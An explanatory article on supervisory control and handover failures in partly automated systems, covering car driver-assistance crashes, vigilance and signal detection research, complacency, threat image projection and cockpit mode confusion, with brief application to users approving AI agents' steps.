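# Handover failures and supervisory control in partly automated systems

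## Supervisory control and the problem of taking over

In supervisory control, an automated system does the moment-to-moment work of a task while a person sets goals, monitors or approves its steps, and intervenes when needed. Pilots fly airliners and operators run power stations this way. Drivers of ordinary cars have begun to do the same, as have users of AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task in many steps with tools such as a command line or a browser. The weak point is the handover, the transfer of control from the machine to the person. In the takeover, which is the person's part of the handover, they must notice that something is wrong, understand it and act in time.

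On the night of 29 March 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 electric car was travelling at 116 km/h on an expressway in the Chinese province of Anhui with its Navigate on Autopilot feature switched on. CarNewsChina's *First fatal accident involving Xiaomi SU7 claims three lives on Chinese highway* (2025) gives Xiaomi's timeline. The feature came on at 10:27:17 p.m. The car issued a mild distraction warning a minute later and a warning to hold the steering wheel at 10:36:48. At 10:44:24, in a stretch of roadworks, it issued an obstacle warning and began to brake. One second later the driver took control and, according to Carscoops, turned the wheel 22 degrees to the left and pressed the brake to 31%, then to 38%. KrASIA's *Three dead in SU7 crash* reports that the car hit a concrete barrier at 97 km/h about three seconds after the takeover. All three people on board died.

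The driver reacted quickly, with a takeover time of about one second. Takeover time runs from a takeover request or critical event to the person's first deliberate control action. But the time budget, which is the time between the request and the moment at which harm can no longer be avoided, was too short. At 116 km/h a car covers about 32 metres every second, so the warning came at most about 130 metres before the barrier. According to Xiaomi's account, relayed by AFP (2025), the car detected an obstacle, issued a warning and handed control to the driver. However, this was a driver-assistance feature, and the driver was responsible for watching the road for the whole seventeen minutes. Xiaomi's data don't show whether a more attentive driver would have seen the barriers sooner, or whether this driver had already seen them when the warning sounded, which would explain the one-second response.

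### The supervisor's five tasks

Much of the vocabulary for such situations comes from Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, Sheridan and Hennessy (1984) trace the term "supervisory control" to the way a manager works with staff, who turn the manager's general directives into detailed actions and report back in summary. In the strict sense of the term, a person sets initial conditions for a computer, adjusts it from time to time and receives information from it, while the computer closes the control loop. Closing the loop means measuring the state of a process, comparing it with the target, acting on the difference and measuring again, as a car's cruise control does with speed.

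Sheridan and Hennessy describe the supervisor's work as a cycle of five steps:

1. **Plan**: decide what the computer should do, and when to shut it down.
2. **Instruct**: program the plan into the computer.
3. **Monitor**: watch the automatic operation to see whether it is satisfactory, and make small adjustments.
4. **Intervene**: break into the automatic loop to stop a task, start another or handle an emergency by hand.
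5. **Learn**: draw on the experience to plan better next time.

Supervisors monitor and adjust in a short loop, while what they learn may take a long time to reach the next plan. Most of their work is therefore intermittent and involves more thinking than hand-eye coordination. But an emergency can require continuous manual control immediately. A variant of the list from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES) adds diagnosing the problem between monitoring and intervening. This addition is useful because a person can see that something is wrong without knowing what it is.

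### Three forms of intermediate autonomy

In a wide range of systems between manual control and full automation, the machine performs the task by itself for long stretches, but its designers still rely on a person for something. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), an engineering standard, describes two examples in its scale of driving automation, which runs from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (full automation). A third example is approval-based oversight, in which an AI agent pauses before certain actions until a person accepts or rejects them.

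| | Partial automation (SAE Level 2) | Conditional automation (SAE Level 3) | AI agent that asks permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who watches | The driver, continuously | The system; the person may look away but must remain able to respond | Nobody continuously; the user looks when the agent pauses |
| Who acts | The system steers and controls speed; the driver does the rest | The system, until the person takes over | The agent, after approval for some steps and without it for others |
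| Who must notice a failure | The driver, with no guarantee of a warning | The system, as a rule; the person, where the failure is evident from the vehicle | The user, from the prompt or from the results |

In an interview with Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2021), one of the people behind the standard described drawing "a very bright line" between Levels 2 and 3. At Level 2 and below, the person in the driver's seat is driving, even with their hands off the wheel and feet off the pedals. The table of roles in Simmons Wavelength's *Level of Driving Automation* requires the Level 2 driver to perform the entire driving task immediately whenever necessary.

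Above the line, the system performs the whole task and the person becomes a "fallback-ready user". FAME's *DDT fallback-ready user* (2025), a glossary entry based on the SAE standard, defines this as someone able to drive who is receptive to the system's requests and to evident failures. The international edition of the standard, excerpted in iTeh Standards' *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, adds that a Level 3 system can keep driving for at least several seconds after a request. If the person never responds, the vehicle may stop in its lane. But the person can't always rely on a request. In one of the text's examples, a tyre bursts at Level 3 and the person has to recognise the failure from the way the car handles. The person may therefore stop watching the road but has to stay awake.

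A car's automation level describes the duties of the person in it and is not evidence of what that person actually does. SAE International states that "role" means the expected role, so a driver who neglects to watch the road is still the driver.

AI agents have no comparable standard that sets the user's duties by level. In their position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out that the user pursues a goal with the agent while also overseeing it. An approval prompt also carries less information than a Level 3 takeover request, which signals that the system needs help. Approval prompts appear before sound and unsound actions alike, so the user has to judge which actions are sound. When a step triggers no prompt, the user can only inspect the results, which Mitchell and colleagues argue does not reliably catch an agent's errors.

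### Bainbridge's argument

Sheridan and Hennessy recorded a reason for keeping a person in this position. People at the time believed that, for most complex processes, a human supervisor was far better than any computer in nonroutine circumstances, partly because engineers could not put the criteria and equations for such circumstances into numbers. A year earlier, Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, had argued that automation undermines the person on whom this belief relies.

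*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is mainly about process plants, with examples from the flight deck. Bainbridge describes a designer who considers operators unreliable and inefficient, and so automates as much as possible. But the designer's own errors can be a major source of trouble. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, an arbitrary collection that the designer may have given little thought to supporting.

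The operator's remaining job is mostly to monitor the system and to take over or call for help when something goes wrong. People are bad at monitoring, and Bainbridge cites experiments published by Mackworth in 1950 as evidence that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. The plant therefore needs automatic alarms, and then somebody has to notice when the alarms fail. Requiring the operator to keep a log does not solve the problem, since people can write down numbers without taking them in. A deeper difficulty is that if the computer decides faster than the operator, on more dimensions and by more exact criteria, the operator cannot check in real time that it is following its rules. The operator can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable.

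Operators lose practice at controlling a process while they only monitor it. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while a novice makes it swing around the target. Bainbridge argues that after a long period of monitoring, the experienced operator may be a novice again. Knowledge of the plant also fades, because people easily retrieve only what they use often, and they acquire this kind of knowledge only by acting and seeing the result. She mentions a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, skills that later generations would never have.

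The operator has to take over when conditions are abnormal. The process then needs unusual actions, so the operator should be more skilled and less loaded than average, but is likely to be neither. The operator also lacks what Bainbridge calls working storage, the running set of predictions and decisions about the process that a person in control keeps in mind. Manual operators might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour early to build it up. The automation may also have hidden the problem by correcting for a drifting variable until the drift was beyond control. Bainbridge concludes that automation gives the operator "a task which is only possible for someone who is in on-line control".

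Her remedies depend on how fast things go wrong. Where shutdown is simple and inexpensive, the plant should shut itself down. Slow failures give a person time to work out what is happening, and frequently drilled responses can buy time in somewhat faster ones. Failures that unfold within a few seconds need a reliable automatic response, and if none is possible and failure would be unacceptable, nobody should build the process. By that rule, the system in Anhui should not have relied on the driver in the last four seconds.

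### What is logic and what needs evidence

Part of this argument requires no experiment. If designers automate everything they can, people are left with the tasks that could not be automated. If a machine hands over control because it cannot handle a situation, the cases people take over are selected for difficulty. A person who performs a task less often gets less practice at it. And nobody can fully verify decisions in real time when doing so takes more speed or capacity than they have.

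These points hold for a chemical plant, a car or an AI agent as long as their premises hold, which they sometimes don't. A Level 3 car that reaches the end of the motorway may hand over control on a clear road when nothing is wrong. Checking an answer can also be far easier than finding it, as with a crossword.

The rest is an empirical question, and Bainbridge's five-page paper offers rather little evidence on it. She calls monitoring for unlikely abnormalities "humanly impossible", which is a strong conclusion to draw from vigilance experiments, and the half-hour figure may not apply to a cockpit or a car. She cites no studies showing that operators stop monitoring effectively once the automation has worked acceptably for a long time, or that unused manual skills deteriorate. The studies she mentions on manual skill compare experienced operators with inexperienced ones, whereas later research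 on skill decay followed the same people over time. Her figure of a quarter to half an hour in the control room comes from process plants.

Some of the experiments she reviews found that automation helped under certain conditions. In one, people controlled a single loop better by hand, but performance in the busier setting of a cockpit simulator was better with an autopilot. In another, pilots using an autopilot reported planning less deeply when the environment was abnormal but more deeply when the aircraft itself had an emergency, presumably because the autopilot left them free to think. Relieving a person of control can therefore also free the attention that a takeover needs. Her argument gives reasons to expect losses, but we cannot tell from it how large they are or whether they outweigh what the automation prevents.

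### The stages of a takeover

To take over, a person has to notice that something needs attention, understand what it is, decide what to do, act, and then stabilise the system, all in quick succession. These steps fail for different reasons.

Supervisors become worse at noticing rare signals the longer they watch for them, an effect called the vigilance decrement. They also miss problems through complacency, which means checking an automated system less than its failure rate and the stakes warrant. Alarms can become ineffective through habituation, in which people respond less to a signal that keeps recurring without consequence.

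Understanding depends on situation awareness. Mitchell and colleagues define this as the perception and comprehension of relevant states of the environment, and the widely used definition by the engineer Mica Endsley adds the projection of what will happen next. People are "out of the loop" when they no longer take part in control and only receive information about it, so their picture of the situation is outdated or missing when they need it. Bainbridge's working storage is a similar idea, since it consists of predictions and decisions rather than raw readings. Supervisory systems make the problem worse because they are layered. Sheridan and Hennessy observe that activity at other levels tends to be hidden, which is efficient in normal operation but makes the state of the system very hard to assess in an emergency. A person can also pay full attention and still be wrong, as in mode confusion,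 the belief that the automation is in one operating state when it is in another.

Automation bias, which means accepting a machine's output instead of checking other available evidence, can impair the operator's decision. So can limited knowledge of the process, because an operator without enough of it cannot devise a new strategy for an unfamiliar fault. Time pressure makes both problems worse. Bainbridge thought people were impressive problem solvers but less effective when rushed.

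Acting and stabilising draw on manual skill. An operator out of practice makes a correction, waits for feedback, and then cannot tell whether a bad reading comes from the original fault or the correction. The operator makes more corrections, and the workload rises. Takeover time does not measure any of this, because it ends with the first control action. The SU7's driver acted within a second but never stabilised the car. More time does not guarantee recovery either. Air France flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, more than four minutes after its autopilot disconnected.

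With an AI agent, the action stage is only a keystroke to accept or reject, so almost all the effort goes into noticing, understanding and deciding, which the user must do afresh at every prompt. According to Mitchell and colleagues, this requires expert judgement of the current step, a grasp of the agent's plan and state, memory of its earlier actions and some foresight about the consequences. Unlike a pilot, who flew the aircraft before engaging the autopilot, a user may have to judge work they had no part in from the start. Stabilising means undoing what the agent has already done, which may be impossible after a payment or a leak of private data.

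## Why people stop watching reliable automation

People must notice a problem before they can take over, and those who watch a system that rarely fails get worse at noticing. They may no longer be able to tell a fault from normal operation, they may see something odd and decide it isn't worth reporting, or they may have looked away. These failures look the same to an outside observer but need different remedies, and much of the research since the 1940s has tried to tell them apart.

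### Mackworth's clock

*Understanding vigilance and its decrement* recounts that Norman Mackworth, a British psychologist, took up the problem in 1943, when Royal Air Force operators were missing German submarines on their airborne radar. Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* describes his test. A six-inch pointer moved around a plain white surface in equal steps, one per second, and participants had to report the rare occasions when it skipped a step. Shalev gives 12 skips in 20 minutes and Gizmodo's *How One Man Beat the Mackworth Clock* gives about 12 per half-hour, so roughly one movement in 100 to 150 was a skip.

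People missed many more skips after the first half-hour, and their detection rate stayed at that lower level for the rest of the session. Those who took a 30-minute break after the first half-hour recovered fully. Mackworth also had some participants wait for telephone instructions during a two-hour watch. Waiting made their detection worse overall, but it rose sharply after a single call, an hour in, encouraged them to try harder. Others watched a second display on which an aircraft entered a supposed danger zone after an hour. Mackworth had warned them to be on high alert and expect more signals when this happened, but this made no difference to their detection.

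Shalev concludes that people lack the capacity to keep up performance over long periods. The telephone call does not fit well with this conclusion, because a call should not restore performance in people whose capacity had run out. In *The vigilance decrement*, a review of 75 years of research, Klein and Feltmate (2025) list the call with rest breaks and performance feedback among the things that reduced or removed the decline. They add that urging people to be especially attentive had no effect, so the interruption may have mattered more than the message.

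Bainbridge's figure of half an hour comes from this work, but attention can decline sooner. According to *Underload on the Road*, most of the decline happens in the first 15 minutes. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, describe a decline within three minutes in a task where people watch a stream of images and respond when one stays on the screen slightly longer than the rest. Shalev leaves open whether such rapid declines and Mackworth's slow one are the same phenomenon.

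### Missing a signal or declining to report it

A fall in detections doesn't by itself show that people perceive less well. Signal detection theory, which researchers began to apply to vigilance in the early 1960s, assumes that every event gives the observer some amount of evidence. Signals give more evidence than non-signals on average, but the two ranges overlap. The observer sets a threshold, the criterion, and reports a signal whenever the evidence exceeds it. Two measures then describe performance:

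d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

H is the hit rate, the share of real signals that the observer reports. F is the false-alarm rate, the share of non-signals that the observer reports as signals. The function z converts a proportion into a distance from the centre of a normal curve, in standard deviations, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Sensitivity, d′, measures how well the observer can tell signals from non-signals. The criterion, c, measures how much evidence the observer needs before reporting a signal, and a higher value means they are more reluctant to report.

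Suppose a supervisor watches 1,000 events early in a shift and 1,000 late in it, and each set contains 20 faults.

| | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| Faults reported, out of 20 | 16 (H = 0.80) | 12 (H = 0.60) |
| False alarms, out of 980 | 49 (F = 0.05) | about 13 (F = 0.013) |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 0.842 + 1.645 = 2.49 | 0.253 + 2.226 = 2.48 |
| Criterion, c | 0.40 | 0.99 |
| Reports per real fault | 3.25 | 1.25 |

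The supervisor now misses eight faults instead of four, but still tells faults from normal events as well as before. They miss more because they want to be surer before reporting a fault. If false alarms had stayed at 5% while hits fell to 60%, d′ would have dropped to 1.90, meaning the supervisor had become worse at telling faults from normal events.

Researchers have disagreed since 1963 about which of these changes takes place. That year, Broadbent and Gregory attributed the effect of a long watch to a stricter criterion, while J. Mackworth and Taylor found that sensitivity fell. Parasuraman later sorted the published tasks by type and found that sensitivity declined only in some tasks where events came quickly and the observer had to compare each one with a standard held in memory. A 1995 meta-analysis of 138 experimental conditions by See and colleagues found losses of sensitivity across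 a much wider range of tasks, with an average effect size of 0.71.

Thomson, Besner and Smilek then questioned the measurements. In most modern vigilance tasks, people make almost no false alarms even at the start. When people become more cautious, their hits fall but their false alarms can't fall much further, so the change shows up in the formula as a loss of sensitivity. To show this, the researchers asked people to report words for four-legged creatures. For one group, they mixed in words for other creatures as lures, which drew more false alarms. When they compared only the responses to targets and lures, the criterion still became stricter but the loss of sensitivity disappeared.

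Fraulini and colleagues have disputed both the theory and the methods of that paper. Klein and Feltmate take a middle position, arguing that low false-alarm rates can produce an apparent loss of sensitivity but that this doesn't justify rejecting such losses in every task. They also stress that the observer may have stopped attending to the display, which neither measure captures. Someone who daydreams for a minute makes no hits or false alarms, which in the totals looks like a stricter criterion combined with lower sensitivity. When researchers reanalysed a large data set with a method that counts such lapses separately, they found evidence for lapses instead of a loss of sensitivity.

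### Rare targets

People also miss rare things when they haven't been watching for long. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, had people look for tools among other objects on a noisy background. When the share of images with a target fell from 50% to 1%, misses rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. This rise in misses is called the low-prevalence effect. Mackworth's skips were over in a moment, whereas a screening image stays in view until the searcher moves on, a difference that *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out. Searchers don't spend longer on each image, even though they could.

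Training doesn't remove the effect. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* reports that expert mammographers in a study by Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe missed 30% of cancers in ordinary clinical work, where cancers are rare, and 12% of the same cancers in a set where cancers were common. Players of a baggage-screening game found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, as the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports.

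A leading explanation is that as targets become rare, searchers demand more evidence before they call something a target, and they give up on each image sooner. Feedback appears to make this worse. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments in which people who learned after each trial whether they were right became less willing to report a target than people who did not. In one test with road hazards, the low-prevalence effect appeared only with feedback. Feedback probably has this effect because people learn from it how rare targets are. A driver with reliable automation probably learns this too, since almost every glance at the road confirms that nothing was wrong.

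### Complacency and automation bias

Participants in those search experiments had to give an answer for every image, but someone supervising automation can skip the check and usually has something else to do.

Checking automation less often as it becomes more reliable can be reasonable. Suppose a check takes k in time and effort, has probability p of catching a failure, and an uncaught failure does harm L, measured on the same scale as k. The check is worth making when p × L is greater than k. If the automation becomes ten times more reliable, p falls to a tenth of its previous value, and a sensible person checks less unless the stakes are very high. The definition of complacency therefore refers to both the failure rate and the stakes. Evidence that people check reliable machines less often is not enough to show that they check too little.

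Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh ran the best-known experiments on complacency in 1993. Participants in a flight simulation tracked a target and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored the engine gauges and sometimes missed a fault. Participants whose routine had constant reliability caught far fewer of the missed faults than those whose routine alternated between high and low reliability. People monitored the gauges well when they had no other task, which suggests that the main problem was how they divided their attention rather than an inability to see the faults. Partial automation in a car resembles the constant condition because it may work without trouble for months, which gives the driver little reason to keep checking.

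Automation bias concerns a single decision more than a pattern of checking. A baggage screener who stops looking at images that the software has marked as clear is complacent. A screener who looks at an image showing the outline of a knife, but passes the bag because the software marked it clear, shows automation bias. The two often occur together, and in both cases the person leaves available evidence unused, but a reminder to look at the images helps only with complacency.

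### The dispute over causes

Psychologists have proposed many causes for the vigilance decrement, and the main ones suggest different remedies. According to resource theory, monitoring is hard work that drains a limited supply of attention, so people need rest. According to the underload account, monitoring gives people too little to do and their minds drift, so they need a more engaging task. *Underload on the Road* applies this account to partly automated driving, where the system has taken over most of what kept the driver busy. Mackworth's rest breaks are consistent with both accounts, because a break would help whether people were tired or bored, but his telephone call is easier to explain by underload.

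A third explanation is that the decline is a reasonable adjustment. People begin a watch expecting more signals than they get, then gradually report fewer, approaching the true rate. The supervisor in the worked example goes from 3.25 reports per real fault to 1.25. Klein and Feltmate describe an analysis of 30 published studies that strongly supported this explanation. It explains why people's criterion for reporting a signal becomes stricter, but not why they look away or doze off. The adjustment can be a rational way to reduce total errors and still be dangerous if a miss does far more harm than a false alarm.

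Other researchers criticize the tasks, Thomson and colleagues for what they can measure and Hancock for how they treat the observer. *The Origins of Passive, Active, and Sleep-Related Fatigue* cites Hancock's work for the view that hard-to-use displays contribute to the decline. If such displays explain most of the decline, designers create much of the problem and could remove it. But displays can't explain all of it, because Klein and Feltmate report a similar decline over time in rats and jumping spiders, and caffeine reduced it in both.

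Klein and Feltmate agree with Broadbent that no single cause will explain everything, and the evidence supports them. For people who supervise automation, the evidence is stronger for a stricter criterion for reporting a problem and for lapses of attention than for a loss of the ability to see the problem. This is fairly good news for designers, because expectations and gaze are easier to change than perception.

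### Drivers who watch

In *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles*, Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton (2018) had participants watch the road for hazards for 40 minutes in a simulated automated vehicle. They detected 30% fewer hazards at the end of the drive than at the beginning, according to Space Daily's *Will automated vehicles take the stress out of driving?* (2018), and their reactions slowed. They also rated the monitoring as demanding and stressful, which fits resource theory better than the idea that they had too little to do. In a follow-up, the ability to react to hazards that the automation could not detect fell by as much as 21% after 40 minutes, according to Auto Dealer Today's *Study* (2019).

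In Rice University's *Warning* (2019), Greenlee said that drivers must stay alert until automation is completely reliable, and that the research "clearly shows that is not happening". That is a strong conclusion to draw from a simulator, where a missed hazard hurts nobody. People also tire of watching the road when they steer for themselves, so the useful comparison is with manual driving. Visual Expert, a consultant's site, cites later work by Greenlee and the same two colleagues as evidence that automation magnifies the effect.

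Glaser, Llaneras and colleagues (2016), in *Relationship Between Driver Eyes-Off-Road Interval and Hazard Detection Performance Under Automated Driving*, gave people visual tasks of various lengths and then showed them a road scene. The time they had spent with their eyes off the road did not affect how often or how quickly they detected an imminent hazard. Glaser and colleagues suggest that such a hazard captures attention automatically when it lies in the driver's field of view. This would not help a driver who is still looking away from the road. The result is compatible with the simulator drives if long monitoring mainly harms the detection of less obvious dangers, which drivers need to spot early.

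A 40-minute session also can't show what happens as people get used to a car. In a four-week field trial by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety in the United States, drivers with a partial-automation system became more likely over time to take their hands off the wheel or do other things. This is closer to complacency than to a vigilance decrement, because it built up over many drives. The trial doesn't establish how much this behaviour adds to crashes, which also depends on how many crashes the automation prevents.

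In March 2018, a test vehicle run by Uber's self-driving unit struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The automated system had detected her but failed to identify her as a pedestrian or predict her path. The safety operator, whose job was to watch the road and intervene, had been looking at her phone. The US National Transportation Safety Board named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It also found that the company had assessed safety risks poorly, supervised its operators ineffectively and lacked adequate ways to deal with their complacency. Uber had earlier reduced the crew of its test vehicles from two people to one.

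The NTSB's criticisms of the company matter more here than d′, c or the dashboard display, because a company that knows people become complacent can check whether its operators are watching. The two measures don't describe a person who is looking at a phone, and a better display would not have helped the operator much.

### What helps

Driver monitoring is meant to automate that check. The car infers attention from the driver's hands on the steering wheel or from a camera aimed at the face, and issues a reminder when attention seems to lapse. A camera can detect where the driver is looking, which a wheel sensor can't, but not whether the driver has understood what is there. Reminders also have to be well timed. In the Anhui crash, the last one came more than seven minutes before the obstacle warning, so even a driver who obeyed it at once could have lost attention again by the roadworks.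 If reminders are frequent, drivers may get used to them and respond less.

Interruptions have the longest record of success. Klein and Feltmate describe an experiment in which people did a version of the clock test while responding to flashes of light. With a 30-second interruption every five minutes, their detection rate and response speed declined much less. A radar operator can take such breaks if a colleague takes over, but a Level 2 driver has no one to take over, and the car must not go unwatched for 30 seconds.

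Attempts to make people search rare-target images more thoroughly have mostly failed. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, list several:

- An eye tracker showed searchers which parts of the image they had not yet looked at. Their searches became no more thorough.
- Forcing people to wait before they answered did not eliminate the effect.
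- Recording them on video improved detection overall but left the penalty for rarity in place.
- Having two people search gave mixed results, and it is expensive.

Changing the instructions worked better. *Eliminating the Low-Prevalence Effect in Visual Search With a Remarkably Simple Strategy* reports that the effect shrank dramatically when people had to pick the item most similar to the target on every trial, whether or not a target was present. But a screener following this instruction would pick out an item from every harmless bag. When other researchers added a second step, in which people decided whether the chosen item was a target, the low-prevalence effect returned.

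Planted test items are more promising. Becker and colleagues had 102 students look for a letter T among Ls in 250 images, 10% of which contained a T. In one version, they scattered 50 extra images through the series, all with a T, and showed the students where the T was after each response. People then found more of the real targets, and false alarms stayed below 2.2%. They also spent longer on images without a target, about 3.0 seconds instead of 2.8 across the two kinds of intervention tested. Becker and colleagues interpreted the result as a gain in sensitivity. With so few false alarms, that interpretation is subject to the measurement problem that Thomson and colleagues identified, but a later eye-tracking experiment also pointed away from a change in criterion. It suggested that the planted items drew people's eyes towards features of the targets they had recently seen.

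The benefit grew with how often the planted items matched the real target, so a screener who sees many planted guns may not get better at finding explosives. The planted items also raised the overall share of targets from 10% to 25%. In a task where real targets almost never occur, reaching that level would take about one planted item for every three real ones, and the experiment doesn't establish whether far fewer would work. In an earlier study, a burst of frequent targets in the middle of a search also improved detection, but *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* notes that it increased false alarms as well. False feedback that leads people to believe they have missed targets can produce a similar improvement. In a mammography task described by Caruso and colleagues, exaggerated feedback about misses made people too ready to report a cancer.

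Airports already plant test items on a large scale through threat image projection, which inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag and gives the screener feedback on their response. Many countries require it, and under European rules screeners who find too few of the false threats must retrain. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) report in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* that screeners at one European airport detected 88% of the projected threats. When 51 professional screeners rated a sample of the images, they judged that 34% contained a visible flaw or an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 8% for threats projected into bags and 65% for those projected onto loose items in a tray. Detection rates for projected threats may therefore not match those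 for real ones, because a screener who learns to spot the flaws can score well and still miss a real weapon.

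## Mode confusion

Even an attentive supervisor can make mistakes when a system has several modes, or operating states in which the same control or display means different things. A mode error is an action that would be right in one mode but is carried out in another, such as typing a password with caps lock on. *Mode Error in Supervisory Control*, a chapter of the textbook *Behind Human Error*, describes mode error as a joint breakdown, because it requires both a user who has lost track of the mode and a machine that responds differently to the same input in different modes.

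Mode confusion is a false belief about which mode is active. It can cause mode errors, but either can occur without the other. A driver who wrongly believes that the car is steering makes no error until the road bends. A person who knows which mode is active can still act out of habit in a way that suits a different one.

### How modes multiply

The best-known account of mode confusion is Sarter and Woods's *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?* (1995). They argue that flexibility adds to a person's work, because someone who can choose among many modes has to know how each one works and keep track of which one is active. Their 1993 report for NASA, *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, contains an earlier version of the argument and the simulator study behind it.

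Early automation had few modes and changed between them only when the operator told it to. By the early 1990s, airliners had a flight management system, a computer that can fly a programmed route from takeoff to landing, and pilots could use it to change altitude in at least five ways. It could also change mode by itself, either when the aircraft reached a preset altitude or to keep it within safe limits. On the Boeing 737-300, for example, if a pilot selects too steep a climb in vertical speed mode, the system switches to another mode to maintain a safe airspeed.

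Even a deliberate input can have an unexpected effect. The Airbus A320 has a mode called OPEN DESCENT, in which the engines go to idle, the aircraft controls its speed by pitching up or down, and the autopilot ignores programmed altitude limits. Pilots normally select it by choosing a lower altitude and pulling a knob. But if the aircraft is within 200 feet of its previous target altitude, choosing a lower altitude is enough to activate the mode. Sarter and Woods believe this contributed to the crash of an A320 at Bangalore in 1990, and that the pilot did not realise how close the aircraft was to the earlier target. By the time the crew discovered what had happened, ten seconds before impact, the idling engines could no longer prevent the crash.

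Their simulator study tested how well pilots understood such systems. Twenty airline pilots flew a 60-minute trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco in a Boeing 737-300 trainer. Fourteen had experience with computerised cockpits, averaging about 1,000 hours, and six were finishing their training. Just before takeoff, the researchers asked how they would abandon the takeoff at 40 knots with the autothrottle on. The autothrottle adjusts engine thrust, and below 64 knots it pushes the thrust levers forward again after the pilot pulls them back, so the pilot has to disconnect it. Sixteen of the 20 left out that step, though three of them remembered it when asked directly. One of the four who included it thought it was just standard procedure and didn't know the reason for it.

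Most of the pilots handled routine tasks well, and the gaps appeared mainly in unusual situations with little time. Only five of the 20 knew at what altitude the go-around mode, which a pilot uses to abandon a landing, becomes available. But several of these results come from what pilots said in answer to questions rather than what they did, so a pilot who forgot to mention the autothrottle might have held the levers back by hand on a real runway, as some said they would.

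### Air Inter flight 148

On the evening of 20 January 1992, an A320 of the French airline Air Inter flew into a mountain on its approach to Strasbourg, killing 87 of the 96 people on board. This account follows the investigation commission's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (French Ministry of Transport and Tourism, 1993). The captain had planned to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees, but the aircraft descended at 3,300 feet a minute.

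The A320's autopilot can hold either a vertical speed or a flight path angle. Pilots set both with the same knob and read both in the same window, and a button in the middle of the panel switches between the two modes. Each click changes the setting by 100 feet a minute in vertical speed mode and by 0.1 degrees in flight path angle mode. Thirty-three clicks from zero therefore produce "33" in one mode, meaning 3,300 feet a minute, and "3.3" in the other. The numerals were three times as large as the letters that identified the mode.

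The two settings are easy to compare with the formula that the aircraft's computer uses:

vertical speed = ground speed × tan(descent angle)

At the 170 knots that the commission used in its analysis, the aircraft covered about 17,200 feet a minute over the ground.

| | Descent angle | Vertical speed |
|---|---|---|
| Flight path angle mode, "3.3" | 3.3° | 17,200 × 0.0577 = about 990 feet a minute |
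| Vertical speed mode, "33" | arctan(3,300 ÷ 17,200) = about 10.9° | 3,300 feet a minute |

The commission gives the intended descent rate as about 800 feet a minute, which is right for a normal approach speed of about 137 knots. The aircraft had not yet slowed to that speed, so the correct rate would have been higher, but it was descending at more than three times either rate.

The aircraft hit the mountain 58 seconds after the descent began. The autopilot limits how sharply it starts a descent, so a request for 6,000 feet a minute begins exactly like one for 1,050. After about 20 seconds, the vertical speed indicator should have turned amber, but both pilots were busy lining the aircraft up with the runway. Twenty-eight seconds before impact, the captain reacted to the rising airspeed by extending the airbrakes, apparently without looking for its cause. In its conclusions, reproduced by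 the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives, the commission describes a sudden peak in workload as the crew corrected their course, prepared the aircraft for landing and began the descent at the same time. Neither pilot knew the A320 well, since the captain had flown it for 162 hours and the co-pilot for 61.

The commission was almost certain, on good physical evidence, that vertical speed mode was active. As an aircraft approaches the selected rate of descent, the autopilot stops pitching the nose down, which leaves a small jolt in the recorded data. The recorded jolt came at around 2,250 feet a minute, which matches the 2,250 expected in vertical speed mode. In simulations of flight path angle mode, it came at about 1,965, even with the steepest angle a pilot can set.

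Why the crew descended in that mode is much less certain. The commission kept three explanations:

- **Mode confusion.** The crew believed that they had selected flight path angle mode. They had forgotten to switch, or they had pressed an identical button near the knob that changes the altitude reading from feet to metres. The commission called this "quite probable".
- **A slip in a known mode.** The captain meant to stay in vertical speed mode but dialled 33 mechanically because he had 3.3 in his head from the briefing. This was also "quite probable".
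- **A fault.** The mode button failed, or the panel sent the autopilot a different number from the one it displayed. The commission considered this "not very probable".

It could not establish any of them with certainty. *Airbus A320-111*, an account by the US Federal Aviation Administration, likewise says that selection of the wrong mode "may have been" the cause. Incident reports suggested that about once in every 100,000 flying hours, an A320 crew made a mode error and did not notice it for some time. A fault that corrupted the selected rate of descent had appeared about once in a million hours. These rates suggest that human error was more likely than a fault, although the commission warned that incident reports tend to understate how often things go wrong.

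If the captain made the slip, he committed a mode error without being confused about the mode, and a more prominent mode label would have given him no new information. Displaying "3300" instead of "33" might have helped him notice either mistake, and Airbus later changed the display to show four digits for vertical speed.

Two earlier flights had made similar descents. Johnson and Pritchett (1995) report in *Experimental Study of Vertical Flight Path Mode Awareness* that crews approaching Gatwick in 1988 and San Diego in 1990 intended a three-degree descent but left the autopilot in vertical speed mode. Both recovered, one after a ground proximity warning. The Air Inter A320 had no such warning system.

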